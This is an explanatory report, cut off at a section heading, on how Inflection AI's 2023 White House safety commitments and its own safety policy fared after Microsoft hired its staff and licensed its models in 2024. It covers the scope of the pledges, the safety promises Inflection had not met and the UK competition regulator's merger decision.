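# Inflection AI's White House safety commitments after Microsoft's 2024 license-and-hire deal

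## The 2023 White House commitments and the license-and-hire deal

Inflection AI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot Pi. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI models. Eight months later Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company, which continued under its own name with new managers. It is not obvious who, if anyone, was still responsible for meeting Inflection's commitments. That depends on how the commitments were worded and how the deal was structured.

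### Who signed, and what they promised

President Biden received the seven companies at the White House on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an unofficial copy of that day's announcement, lists both Inflection and Microsoft, so each company made the same commitments for itself. Eight more companies joined in September, in what the White House called a "second round" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined last. By then there were two texts, with different rules on which models they covered, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) does not indicate which one Apple signed.

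| Date | Signatories | Models that the model-specific pledges cover |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Those more powerful than the industry frontier |
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Those more powerful than the company's own best model |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple | Unclear |

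The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a one-page preface followed by three pages of commitments. In shortened form, each signatory undertakes to:

1. red-team its models, which means setting testers from inside and outside the company to make them behave harmfully, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias;
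2. share information about risks with other companies and governments, through a forum or similar body;
3. guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and that let whoever holds them run it) against intruders and insiders;
4. reward outsiders for reporting faults, for instance through a bug bounty;
5. develop watermarks or other means by which users can recognize AI-generated sound and images;
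6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits, the safety tests and the uses it suits;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build and deploy advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can check some of the commitments, such as whether a company published a report on its new model. Others are much vaguer. Under the seventh pledge, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done. Because the text doesn't define when a company has done enough, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies.

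The commitments also have gaps in substance. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the watermarking pledge does not cover text, that nothing governs whether a company publishes a model's weights, and that no clause ties a model's release to its red-teaming results. A company could test a model, find a serious hazard and release the model anyway without breaching the letter of the first pledge.

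### Which models counted

The July text first says that pledges about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. Five of the eight pledges contain this limit, those on red-teaming, weight security, rewards for finding faults, watermarking and public reports. The other three, on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's great problems, apply to a signatory regardless of what it builds.

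So those five commitments did not cover any model already on the market on the day of signing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also interprets the clause as covering only the next generation of models in its client note, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

The clause doesn't make clear what "current" means. If it means current in July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its rivals, and more models pass it over the years. If it means current at the time of each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and only a model that beats everything else on the market counts. A model released in 2025 that outdid GPT-4 but trailed the best of its own year would be in scope on the first reading but not on the second. The examples slightly favor the first reading, since they are all models from 2023 or earlier, but they would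 also fit the second. The difference is large for a small company, which on the second reading could release models for years without having to red-team or publicly report on any of them.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), keeps the eight pledges but now applies the model-specific ones to anything stronger than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This suited new signatories such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which were not competing to build the most powerful general model. Under the July wording, most of their releases would probably never have been covered.

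The September text is softer in other respects. It adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing an AI system. It calls for red-teaming to cover the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and it makes both testing and information sharing subject to privacy law, regulation and the company's contractual obligations.

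The new yardstick probably applied only to the eight companies that signed in September, leaving Inflection and the other July signatories with the original version. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, which suggests one text amended for everyone, but the evidence for that is thin. The White House's September announcement listed what "these eight" companies were committing to, and mentioned the first seven only as having made commitments in July. OpenAI, a July signatory, still had the July yardstick on its own page about the pledges, *Moving AI governance forward*, in November 2025. There is no evidence that Inflection, Microsoft or any other of the seven accepted the September wording. Under the July version, the five model-specific pledges applied to an Inflection model only if it outdid the whole industry's models, whereas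 the September version would have covered each new model that was Inflection's best so far.

### How long the pledges last, and whom they bind

Both texts say that companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither text includes an end date or a procedure for leaving, and neither specifies whose regulations count, how much overlap is enough, or who decides.

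Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI evidently did not end the pledges, because the White House signed up Apple nine months later. Newer laws make it harder to tell whether the pledges still apply. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both impose binding duties on developers. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 covers tests for severe risks and the protection of model weights. These are the subjects of the first and third pledges, but they are far removed from others, such as watermarking and research on discrimination. The duration clause treats the eight pledges as a single package, with no provision for ending them separately, though a signatory might argue that such laws have released it from part of what it promised.

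For the Inflection case, the more important gaps concern who is bound by the commitments. The text refers throughout to "companies making this commitment" but does not define a company and has no clause on successors, subsidiaries or other affiliates. It does not address a signatory licensing its models to another party, or extend the signatory's duties to the license holder. It mentions employees as people who might leak the weights, and as trust and safety teams for the company to empower. The pledges do not carry over to an employee's next employer, and they do not require the company to keep enough employees to carry out the testing it has promised.

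Nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance, either. *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted at the outset that the pledges left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. More than a year later, Wang and colleagues also concluded that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. The reports required by the sixth pledge cover a company's models rather than whether it is keeping its commitments, and a company that releases no model in scope does not have to produce any. A signatory that lost nearly all its staff had no office to notify and no duty to notify anyone.

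No later administration appears to have formally withdrawn the pledges. President Trump overrode Biden's executive order after taking office, but that order was separate from the companies' promises. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, recounts the override and compares the 2023 pledges with Trump's policy without mentioning any repeal of the pledges. The closest thing to a replacement is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX AI) signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to internal controls, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluation; Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds board oversight.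 Neither Microsoft nor Inflection signed, so the accord is unlikely to have replaced anything they had promised.

In March 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODAloop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). So if a signatory takes the text off its site, that is weak evidence that it has given up the commitments.

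### A deal that leaves the company standing

In a license-and-hire deal, one company (the receiving company) hires most or the key part of another's staff and licenses its technology, but does not buy the company. The other company (the remaining company) continues as a legal entity and still owns its name, products and intellectual property. Lawyers and economists often call this a "reverse acquihire". Hutchinson (2026), in the *Harvard Business Law Review*, prefers "pracquisition", for "practically an acquisition".

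In the older form of acquihire, a buyer bought a small company outright for its people and often wound it down soon afterwards, whereas in the reverse form the company survives. A panel of competition specialists drew this distinction in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) traces the practice from salvaging failed startups to deals worth billions of dollars.

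The deal begins with job offers to the founders and top engineers, on terms that reward them for staying. The hiring company also gets a non-exclusive license, which lets it use the technology while the owner remains free to use it and license it to others. According to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, the license fee also frequently serves to pay off the startup's investors, who would otherwise hold shares in a company without its engineers, and there is often a further payment to head off a lawsuit over poaching staff. The startup then continues with whatever people and money it has left, and the Federation of American Scientists describes such companies as often hollowed out.

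The main reason to license a startup's technology and hire its staff, rather than buy the company, is to avoid merger review. In the United States, the parties to a large enough purchase must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before closing it. Fridman (2026) writes in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that Microsoft and Inflection filed no notice, although their deal had nearly the same effect on competition as an acquisition, and that Amazon, Google and Meta soon followed their example. According to Hutchinson, a company also saves the ordinary costs of a purchase. There is some dispute about the loophole. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* likens the deal more to an employment contract with a talented team than to an acquisition, while *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), an economics paper, argues that its effects may be close enough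 to those of an acquihire to warrant the same regulatory treatment.

According to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson announced in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine these deals, and no regulator had yet unwound one. But Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* reports that he saw no single rule for when a talent deal becomes a reportable acquisition.

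Alder is a hypothetical startup with 50 employees. Investors have put in $200 million and hold 70% of the shares, and the founders and staff hold the other 30%. A large company, Birch, could buy Alder for $500 million. Instead it hires 45 of the employees, on pay packages worth $150 million over four years, and pays Alder $300 million for a non-exclusive license plus $20 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Alder keeps $30 million for operations and distributes the other $290 million to its shareholders. The investors receive $203 million, slightly more than they put in, and the founders and staff receive $87 million. The deal costs Birch $470 million, close to the purchase price, and gives it most of the team and the right to use the models. Alder still has five employees, its name, its product and the models, which it may license to Birch's competitors.

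In ordinary hiring, by contrast, Birch might hire away three engineers with better pay. Alder would get nothing for them, no license would change hands, and the other 47 would carry on. If Birch bought Alder, it would own the whole company, including its contracts and debts, and Alder would no longer have an independent business to run.

Suppose Alder had signed the July commitments. If it lost three engineers, it would still have the people to red-team its next model and write the report. If a buyer acquired its shares, Alder would still be the company that made the commitments, and its new owner would control the staff and weights needed to keep them. After the license-and-hire deal, the commitments as worded would still apply to Alder, which would have only five people left. The 45 people who knew how to carry them out would work for Birch, which would be bound only by its own commitments.

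## What Inflection promised and what it could show before the deal

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022. Suleyman had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, where Simonyan had also worked, and Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. Their product was Pi, a chatbot released in May 2023 and designed to be an empathetic personal companion rather than an office tool. Pi ran on models that Inflection trained itself. The company described Inflection-1 in a technical memo in June 2023, announced Inflection-2 that November, and released Inflection-2.5 in March 2024, less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal.

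In that short time the company made two sets of safety promises in its own words, one alongside the White House commitments and one for the British government. Some went further than the White House had asked.

### The July post

Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), published on the day of the White House announcement, links to the full list of commitments and highlights three. Under the heading "Challenge and red-team everything", the company wrote that an internal safety team continuously tested its models for risks and worked with outside experts. It said it maintained a public list of its product's known limitations and had a forthcoming paper on the safety of its systems. It also promised to give governments and other companies key findings about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

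"Everything" is much broader than the White House text, which required red-teaming only for models beyond the industry frontier. But Inflection's post also says the partnership is about "the very largest AI models", and its sentences on testing are in the present tense, so they may only describe what the safety team was already doing. The promise on information is firmer than the White House version, because Inflection wrote that it "will share" its findings, whereas the White House text has companies "work toward" sharing information and join a forum for it.

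The post also called for a law to keep AI and chatbots out of electioneering and promised more safety publications and "significant collaborations" soon, without naming any.

### The October policy

Inflection's second set of promises was longer. Before hosting an international AI Safety Summit, the UK government asked several leading AI companies to outline their policies in nine areas, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Inflection replied with *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)* (2023), dated 30 October. It covers how the company scales up its models, tests them, selects training data, secures its systems, watches for misuse, reports on its models, receives reports of faults, studies risks and labels AI-generated material.

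The most concrete promises are about launches. An in-house safety team reviewed each candidate model before release, and a model that failed the company's internal standards could not launch. These standards covered areas including harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content. The team did not answer to product or technical staff, and it could make the company delay a launch or limit or scrap a feature. Inflection also used outside specialists for red-teaming. Mental health professionals had helped it check how its models handled sensitive conversations, and it was investigating whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. It was expanding this work to chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers. The policy doesn't mention testing for help with cyberattacks or for self-replication, which are both on the White House list.

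After a launch, the same team monitored the platform around the clock. Automatic "tripwires" alerted on-call staff to unusual behavior, such as a systematic effort to defeat the model's safety rules. Staff could then block the user and add fixes. Inflection was also experimenting with language models to help detect misuse.

These promises depended on having staff to review the model, answer alerts at night and tell managers when a launch had to wait. Inflection still described itself as a small team in November 2023, and the policy does not give the number of safety staff.

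Inflection AI disclosed less in other areas. Its lawyers and chief executive reviewed all training data, with no outside check. It restricted access to data and code, but gave few details of its security beyond calling it competitive with the best in the field. Wang and colleagues gave the company no credit for protecting model weights, partly because its policy does not mention restricting access to them. Inflection promised to check that its models were safe at each increase in size, but did not specify a capability level at which it would pause or add protections.

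Inflection would probably have lost points for its lack of thresholds in the main academic review of these policies, had the reviewers included it. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies on 42 practices recommended by the British government, with up to two points for each. Anthropic did best with 82%, followed by Microsoft and Google DeepMind with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI lost points mainly because they had not yet published scaling policies of their own. The review covered the policies that the six companies had released on 27 October, three days before the date on Inflection's.

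The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, also left Inflection out. Its post *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) explains in a footnote that Inflection was a late addition to the list. Matthew Gray, who read the other six policies for the post, often found little in them to evaluate and argued that a meaningful judgment would have to consider each company's track record. Inflection's record can be partly checked because the company attached dates to some of its promises.

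### What had come due by March 2024

| Promise | When due | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of known limitations | Already in place in July 2023 | Kept, by the company's own account |
| Technical safety paper | "Forthcoming" in July 2023, the "next milestone" in October | Apparently never published |
| Bug bounty opened more widely to the public | End of 2023 | Probably still a closed pilot |
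| Research on personal AI | "As we enter 2024" | No sign of any |
| Safety documentation with each new model | No date; the process was being set up in October 2023 | None in either launch post |

The safety paper was to follow the June 2023 memo, which reported Inflection-1's results on standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues looked for company documents published up to the end of 2024, nine months after the deal. They found no safety evaluations from Inflection, no discussion of a model's societal risks and no results from adversarial testing. A technical paper on safety would almost certainly have included at least one of these. The researchers acknowledge that companies often remove or bury documents, so the search could have missed a paper that was online only briefly. But neither of Inflection's launch posts mentions a safety paper, though both would have been natural places to do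 so.

The evidence on the bug bounty is weaker. After signing the White House commitments, Inflection started a closed pilot in which it invited security researchers to look for ordinary security flaws and for prompts that could defeat the model's safeguards. It reported in October that the pilot had helped it fix problems faster. Wang and colleagues, citing the October policy, give the company credit for this pilot and do not mention a wider program, but they had little reason to look for one because the pilot was enough to earn the point. Neither launch post mentions a public bounty, although such a program needs publicity to attract researchers, so Inflection probably missed the deadline.

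The research on personal AI mattered most for a product like Pi. Inflection AI expected personal AIs to help people grow "intellectually and emotionally" over years or even decades, and accepted that this required understanding the risks through psychology and sociology. It was building an internal team to research these questions. The policy names no specific risk, such as users becoming dependent on the chatbot or withdrawing from other people.

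By March 2024 the company had plenty of relevant data. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reported that Pi had six million monthly users and that conversations averaged 33 minutes, with one in ten lasting over an hour. About 60% of the people who used Pi in a given week came back the next. Inflection presented these figures as signs of success, and the post contains no research on how the conversations affected users. A psychological study might not have counted toward any of Wang and colleagues' indicators, so the fact that they don't mention one does not prove that none existed. The deadline was also loose enough to stretch into the spring.

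The promise of safety documentation is easier to check. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), which announced the company's new model, includes four tables of benchmark results and one paragraph on safety. In that paragraph, Inflection says that its safety team was having the models "rigorously evaluated" and that it was the first company to sign the White House commitments, but it reports no test results. In the company's defense, the post marked the end of training rather than a release. Inflection still had to make the model safe for use in Pi, and could have published the documentation then.

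That defense doesn't work for Inflection-2.5, which was already available to all Pi users when the company announced it. The post covers mathematics, physics and coding in detail, but its only statement on safety is that Pi had kept its "extraordinary safety standards". Inflection had also found that nearly a quarter of the examples in three categories of MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, had wrong answers or flawed questions, and it published a corrected version. If it had time for that, it could presumably have published a page of red-teaming results. But it had promised only "applicable" documentation, which left it to decide what was needed.

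### Whether any Inflection model was in scope

Under the July wording, a missing safety report breached the White House commitments only if the model was more powerful overall than the industry frontier. Wang and colleagues scored every signatory on its flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not the model met that condition. Inflection satisfied 11 of their 30 indicators, or 36.7%, compared with an average of just over half. Four of the 11 were for watermarking, which Inflection received automatically because its flagship models did not generate images or audio. Without those four, its score would be 7 out of 26, or 27%. This is a poor result for public evidence of safety work, but it does not show that Inflection broke a pledge.

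Inflection's claims about its own models are the best evidence on the scope of its commitments. Inflection-1 was already in use when the company signed. Inflection later estimated that the model reached about 72% of GPT-4's average performance with about 4% of GPT-4's training computation.

Inflection-2 was much stronger. Inflection AI trained it on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using roughly 10²⁵ calculations, and called it the "second most capable" language model in the world. It beat Google's PaLM 2 Large on most standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions ranging from high school to professional level, it also beat Anthropic's Claude 2 and came second to GPT-4. The newsletter Synthedia pointed out in *Inflection AI Announces Inflection-2 LLM with Significantly Improved Performance* that the launch post mostly avoided direct comparisons with OpenAI's models. When the newsletter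 added GPT-4's scores to Inflection's chart, Inflection-2 came close on a couple of tests.

Inflection AI claimed that Inflection-2.5 achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training computation. The software developer and blogger Willison (2024) wrote that he hadn't known GPT-4's training computation was public knowledge. He said that if Inflection's claims held up, the model belonged in the same class as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large.

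No model that Inflection released before the deal was in scope, whether the frontier means the best models of July 2023 or moves with the industry. Inflection could claim that Inflection-2 beat Claude 2 and PaLM 2, two of the models named in the July text, but not GPT-4, and a win on one benchmark would not have made it more powerful "overall". Inflection-2.5 also fell short of GPT-4 by the company's own figures, which are more likely to overstate its models' power than understate it, since Inflection had an incentive to present them favorably. A threshold that moved with the industry would have been at least as high in March 2024, because GPT-4 was still on sale and had new competitors.

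If the September wording had applied to Inflection, it would have covered both Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5. Inflection released Inflection-2.5 without a public safety report, which would then have been hard to reconcile with the sixth pledge.

When Inflection-2 launched, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Inflection expected to release a model about ten times larger in roughly six months. Such a model could well have outperformed GPT-4, and might have been Inflection's first to cross the July threshold and trigger the five model-specific pledges. Inflection had not released such a model when it made its deal with Microsoft.

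Only the three pledges without a scope limit applied to Inflection in March 2024: information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's great problems. On information sharing, Wang and colleagues credited Inflection with membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a forum set up by a government agency, but found no evidence that it shared non-public information with other companies or with governments. Membership may have been enough to meet the White House pledge, in which joining a forum is the only definite step, but it falls short of what Inflection had promised in its own post.

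On societal risks, Wang and colleagues credited Inflection for its work with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and for the authority of its safety team. Google was the only other company of the 16 to earn the point for empowering such a team. Inflection's point rests on the company's own description in its October policy. Wang and colleagues found no published evidence of work on privacy or of Inflection's own contributions to safety research, and nothing under the pledge on society's great problems. Some of the work they credited may have come after the deal, because their evidence runs to the end of 2024.

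The promises in the October policy also covered models below the industry frontier. Inflection promised safety documentation for "each new model", and neither the wider bug bounty nor the research on personal AI depended on how powerful the models were. By March 2024, the company's clearest unfinished obligations therefore came from its own policy rather than from the White House text. Inflection had never used the scope limit as an excuse. In October it linked its expert red-teaming and its bug bounty to the July commitments, although those pledges didn't strictly apply to any of its models.

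## What moved to Microsoft in March 2024 and what stayed

Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues. The best public record of the companies' other agreements is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a 56-page decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The decision draws on internal documents from both companies, lists the agreements and explains why the CMA treated them as a merger. The CMA removed the prices, the headcounts and many quotations from internal documents before publishing it, so the sums and staff numbers have to come from news reports, most of which rely on unnamed sources.

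### The terms of the deal

Microsoft and Inflection's letter of intent is dated 1 March, a presentation to Microsoft's board 12 March, and the agreement on transitional support 18 March. When Inflection launched Inflection-2.5 that month and vouched for Pi's safety, it was already negotiating a deal that would remove most of the people responsible for it.

The CMA divides the deal into five parts, beginning with the staff. Microsoft offered jobs to all or most of Inflection's employees, and almost all accepted, though a few stayed or went elsewhere. Inflection had about 70 employees and would not tell Bloomberg (2024) how many would remain. Suleyman became chief executive of a new organization, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2024), told employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*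 that the new organization would focus on Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

The second part was a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as of the agreement date. According to the CMA, the license covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing chatbots and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The CMA redacted the list of what the license included, so it is not certain that Microsoft received the model weights. It probably did, since The Information reported that the license would let Microsoft sell Inflection's models on Azure, its cloud service. If so, a second company held copies of models that Inflection had promised to test and monitor.

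Third, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any right to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff, in return for a payment. Fourth, Microsoft enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.

The fifth part was a transition agreement, in which Microsoft agreed to assign some of the former Inflection employees to give Inflection "ad hoc" engineering and technical support for a limited period. Inflection's new staff needed this help to keep some of its operations going. The CMA redacted the length of the period and which operations needed the help, so it is unclear whether the support covered safety work, such as the automatic tripwires described in Inflection's October policy. If it did, Inflection depended on Microsoft employees to do some of what it had promised.

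Microsoft also took over computing capacity. Inflection had been building a cluster of AI chips with Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave. The cluster had more than 3,500 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2023, according to Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023), and insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023) reported a plan for 22,000. The CMA wrote in one place that Microsoft had acquired compute clusters and in another that Microsoft had acquired access to them, and it redacted the details. The week of the deal, Inflection was trying to offload computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Scooping Up Most* (2024).

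Losing chips and staff made Inflection unlikely to build the much larger model it had planned for 2024. That model might have been its first to come under the model-specific White House pledges.

### The price and who received it

The Information first reported the price, about $650 million. Bloomberg's source broke it down into $620 million for the license and around $30 million for the waiver. The total excludes the line of credit, which the CMA counted as part of what Microsoft gave for the deal, and the pay packages of the people Microsoft hired.

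Accounts of what the investors received are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg reported that the deal would repay them in full, with a modest return. *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, a Reuters report by Hu and Varghese, put the return for the venture firms Greylock and Dragoneer and some others at 1.5 times their original investment. A payment of $650 million could have covered that return on at most $433 million of investment, but insideHPC put Inflection's total funding at $1.525 billion.

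The payout must therefore have excluded most of the funding, unless Inflection added a lot of its own cash. Such an exclusion is plausible because Hu and Varghese describe the largest funding round as a mix of cash and cloud credit, with Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors. Bloomberg reported that the investors also kept their shares in Inflection. Either way, much of the license fee went to shareholders, and Inflection would have had to pay for future safety work from the line of credit, new sales and whatever remained of the fee.

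| What moved to Microsoft | What stayed with Inflection |
|---|---|
| Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of about 70 staff | Hoffman as a director, a few staff and a new chief executive, Sean White |
| The team's know-how | Temporary technical support from former staff |
| A non-exclusive license to intellectual property existing in March 2024 | Ownership of that property, and the right to use it and license it to others |
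| Work on developing consumer AI, now directed at Copilot | Pi, its users and their data, and the plan to sell AI to businesses |
| Compute clusters, or access to them | Any remaining capacity, some of which Inflection wanted to offload |
| Freedom from lawsuits over the hiring | The license and waiver payments, and a larger line of credit |
| No safety commitment, as far as the published terms show | The company name under which Inflection had made its commitments |

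Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because it would have brought no material synergies. Microsoft already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Many of Inflection's safety promises concerned how it operated Pi, the part of the business Microsoft did not want.

### How the CMA decided that this was a merger

The CMA can review a deal under the Enterprise Act 2002 if two or more "enterprises" cease to be distinct, the deal is large enough by turnover or share of supply, and the CMA acts within about four months. Most of the argument was over whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise.

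The Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it need not be a company. A group of employees can be one if their know-how allows a business activity to continue, but "bare assets" don't count. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, Britain's Supreme Court distinguished between taking over a business and obtaining only what the buyer could have found by buying equipment and hiring people in the open market.

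Take Birch, the hypothetical company that hired 45 of Alder's 50 employees. If Birch had instead hired 45 engineers from 45 different companies and licensed a model from another, it would have the ingredients of an AI lab, but nobody else's business would have continued inside it. The 45 people from Alder already know each other, the product and the models. They could leave Alder on Friday and take up the same work at Birch on Monday. The CMA calls this economic continuity, and it looked for it in four steps:

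1. It identified what Inflection did before the deal. Most of the staff worked on personal AI, meaning Pi and the models behind it, while a service for business customers was at a preliminary stage.
2. It identified what Microsoft obtained, which was the core team, its know-how, the license and the clusters.
3. It asked whether this was worth more to Microsoft than the same assets acquired separately. The CMA thought so, because Microsoft gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that could start at once.
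4. It asked whether the extra value came from the fact that Inflection had already been using these assets together. The CMA found that it did, and that the former Inflection team was carrying on at least the company's consumer AI work within Microsoft.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's capabilities for developing foundation models and chatbots. The team and its know-how would have been enough for this finding without the clusters, and the license strengthened the case.

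### Microsoft's objections

Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals who chose to resign and accept its offers. It said that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance and that nobody knew in advance how many people would join. The CMA replied that the waiver had to be in place before the offers went out, and that Microsoft and Inflection had made commitments to each other to keep the team together. It considered Microsoft's willingness to hire people one by one normal in a market where AI staff are scarce. The CMA's argument is stronger, because a company that is only recruiting individuals does not usually pay their employer about $30 million first.

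Microsoft said the license was meant to let the new staff use what they knew without being sued. This may well be true, but it doesn't help Microsoft much. If the staff needed the license to keep using their Inflection know-how, that suggests they were continuing their Inflection work. The license fee is weaker evidence for either side, because much of it apparently went to paying off investors.

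Microsoft's strongest argument was that Inflection still owned its products and intellectual property and could license them to anyone, so it controlled its own "commercial destiny". When Inflection published plans for Pi and its business service in August 2024, Microsoft sent them to the CMA as further evidence. The CMA did not dispute that Inflection had kept its products and intellectual property. But it needed to show only that part of Inflection's activities had moved, and it thought that intellectual property in this field soon loses its value without a team to keep developing it.

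Microsoft also described Inflection as an "AI studio" whose consumer and business products were inseparable. On this view, nothing had continued at Microsoft, because it had not taken on the whole studio. Inflection AI's announcement on the day of the deal, *The new Inflection* (2024), likewise claimed that the company had "long planned" to offer its technology to developers and businesses. But the CMA found very few internal documents from before the deal that discussed a business service, and those treated it as secondary to personal AI.

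The finding has limits. The CMA removed most of the quotations it relied on to show continuity, including what Suleyman told staff on the day of the announcement and what Microsoft's board expected of the team, so outsiders cannot check how strong they were. It also decided the case in the first phase of its procedure, which requires it to believe only that a merger situation "is or may be" present. Since the CMA later cleared the deal, Microsoft had little reason to challenge the finding in court.

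The CMA called what Microsoft had acquired the "Target Enterprise" and treated Inflection after the deal as a third party. Under merger control, therefore, part of the old Inflection had continued inside Microsoft, separate from the company that kept the name. The White House had listed the company as making the safety commitments. The CMA's finding only gave it the power to review the deal. Successor liability, a separate body of law, governs whether promises can transfer to a new owner along with staff and assets.

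### Why the CMA cleared the deal

Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. The merging businesses must together supply at least 25% of some kind of product in the UK, and the deal must increase that share. The CMA has wide discretion over what to measure, and it chose February 2024 visits to the websites of 14 chatbots. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of those visits.

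Nearly all of that was ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it thought the 2019 investment had given Microsoft material influence over OpenAI's policy. Copilot and Pi each had no more than 5% of visits, so without ChatGPT their combined share would have been far short of 25%, and on this measure the CMA would have had no power to review the deal.

The CMA then considered whether the deal was likely to reduce competition substantially, first in consumer chatbots and then in foundation models. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, well behind the ninth, and its share was not growing. Inflection had invested heavily in what it called Pi's emotional intelligence, but this could not be measured objectively, and most competitors saw limited value in it or knew little about Inflection's version. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection, and potential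 business customers could not name any feature that made Inflection's models stand out. The CMA concluded that Inflection lacked strong innovation capabilities compared with its competitors and was unlikely to become a close rival to Microsoft.

The CMA invited comments in April, opened its formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It did not refer the deal for an in-depth investigation.

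### The absence of safety commitments from the record

The published decision does not mention the White House commitments, Inflection's October policy or any other safety promise. The word "safety" appears only as one of several qualities, such as speed and price, by which people might compare AI products. "Safeguards" appears in a description of the work needed to turn a foundation model into a chatbot.

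The CMA redacted part of the waiver agreement, some of the conditions on the job offers and several things that Inflection did at the same time as the deal, and any of these could have concerned safety. Still, if a safety promise had mattered to the CMA's reasoning, the published text would probably show some trace of it. The CMA had no particular reason to ask about one, since its task was to decide whether the deal would harm competition.

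The decision also leaves it unclear what happened to Inflection's safety team. The CMA's description of Inflection's staff before the deal includes software engineers, product designers, managers, recruiters and administrators, but not safety staff. Almost everyone went to Microsoft, so most of the safety team probably did too.

Press coverage paid the promises little more attention. Bloomberg's report on the payment mentions the White House commitments only in a photo caption.

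### The European Commission and Germany

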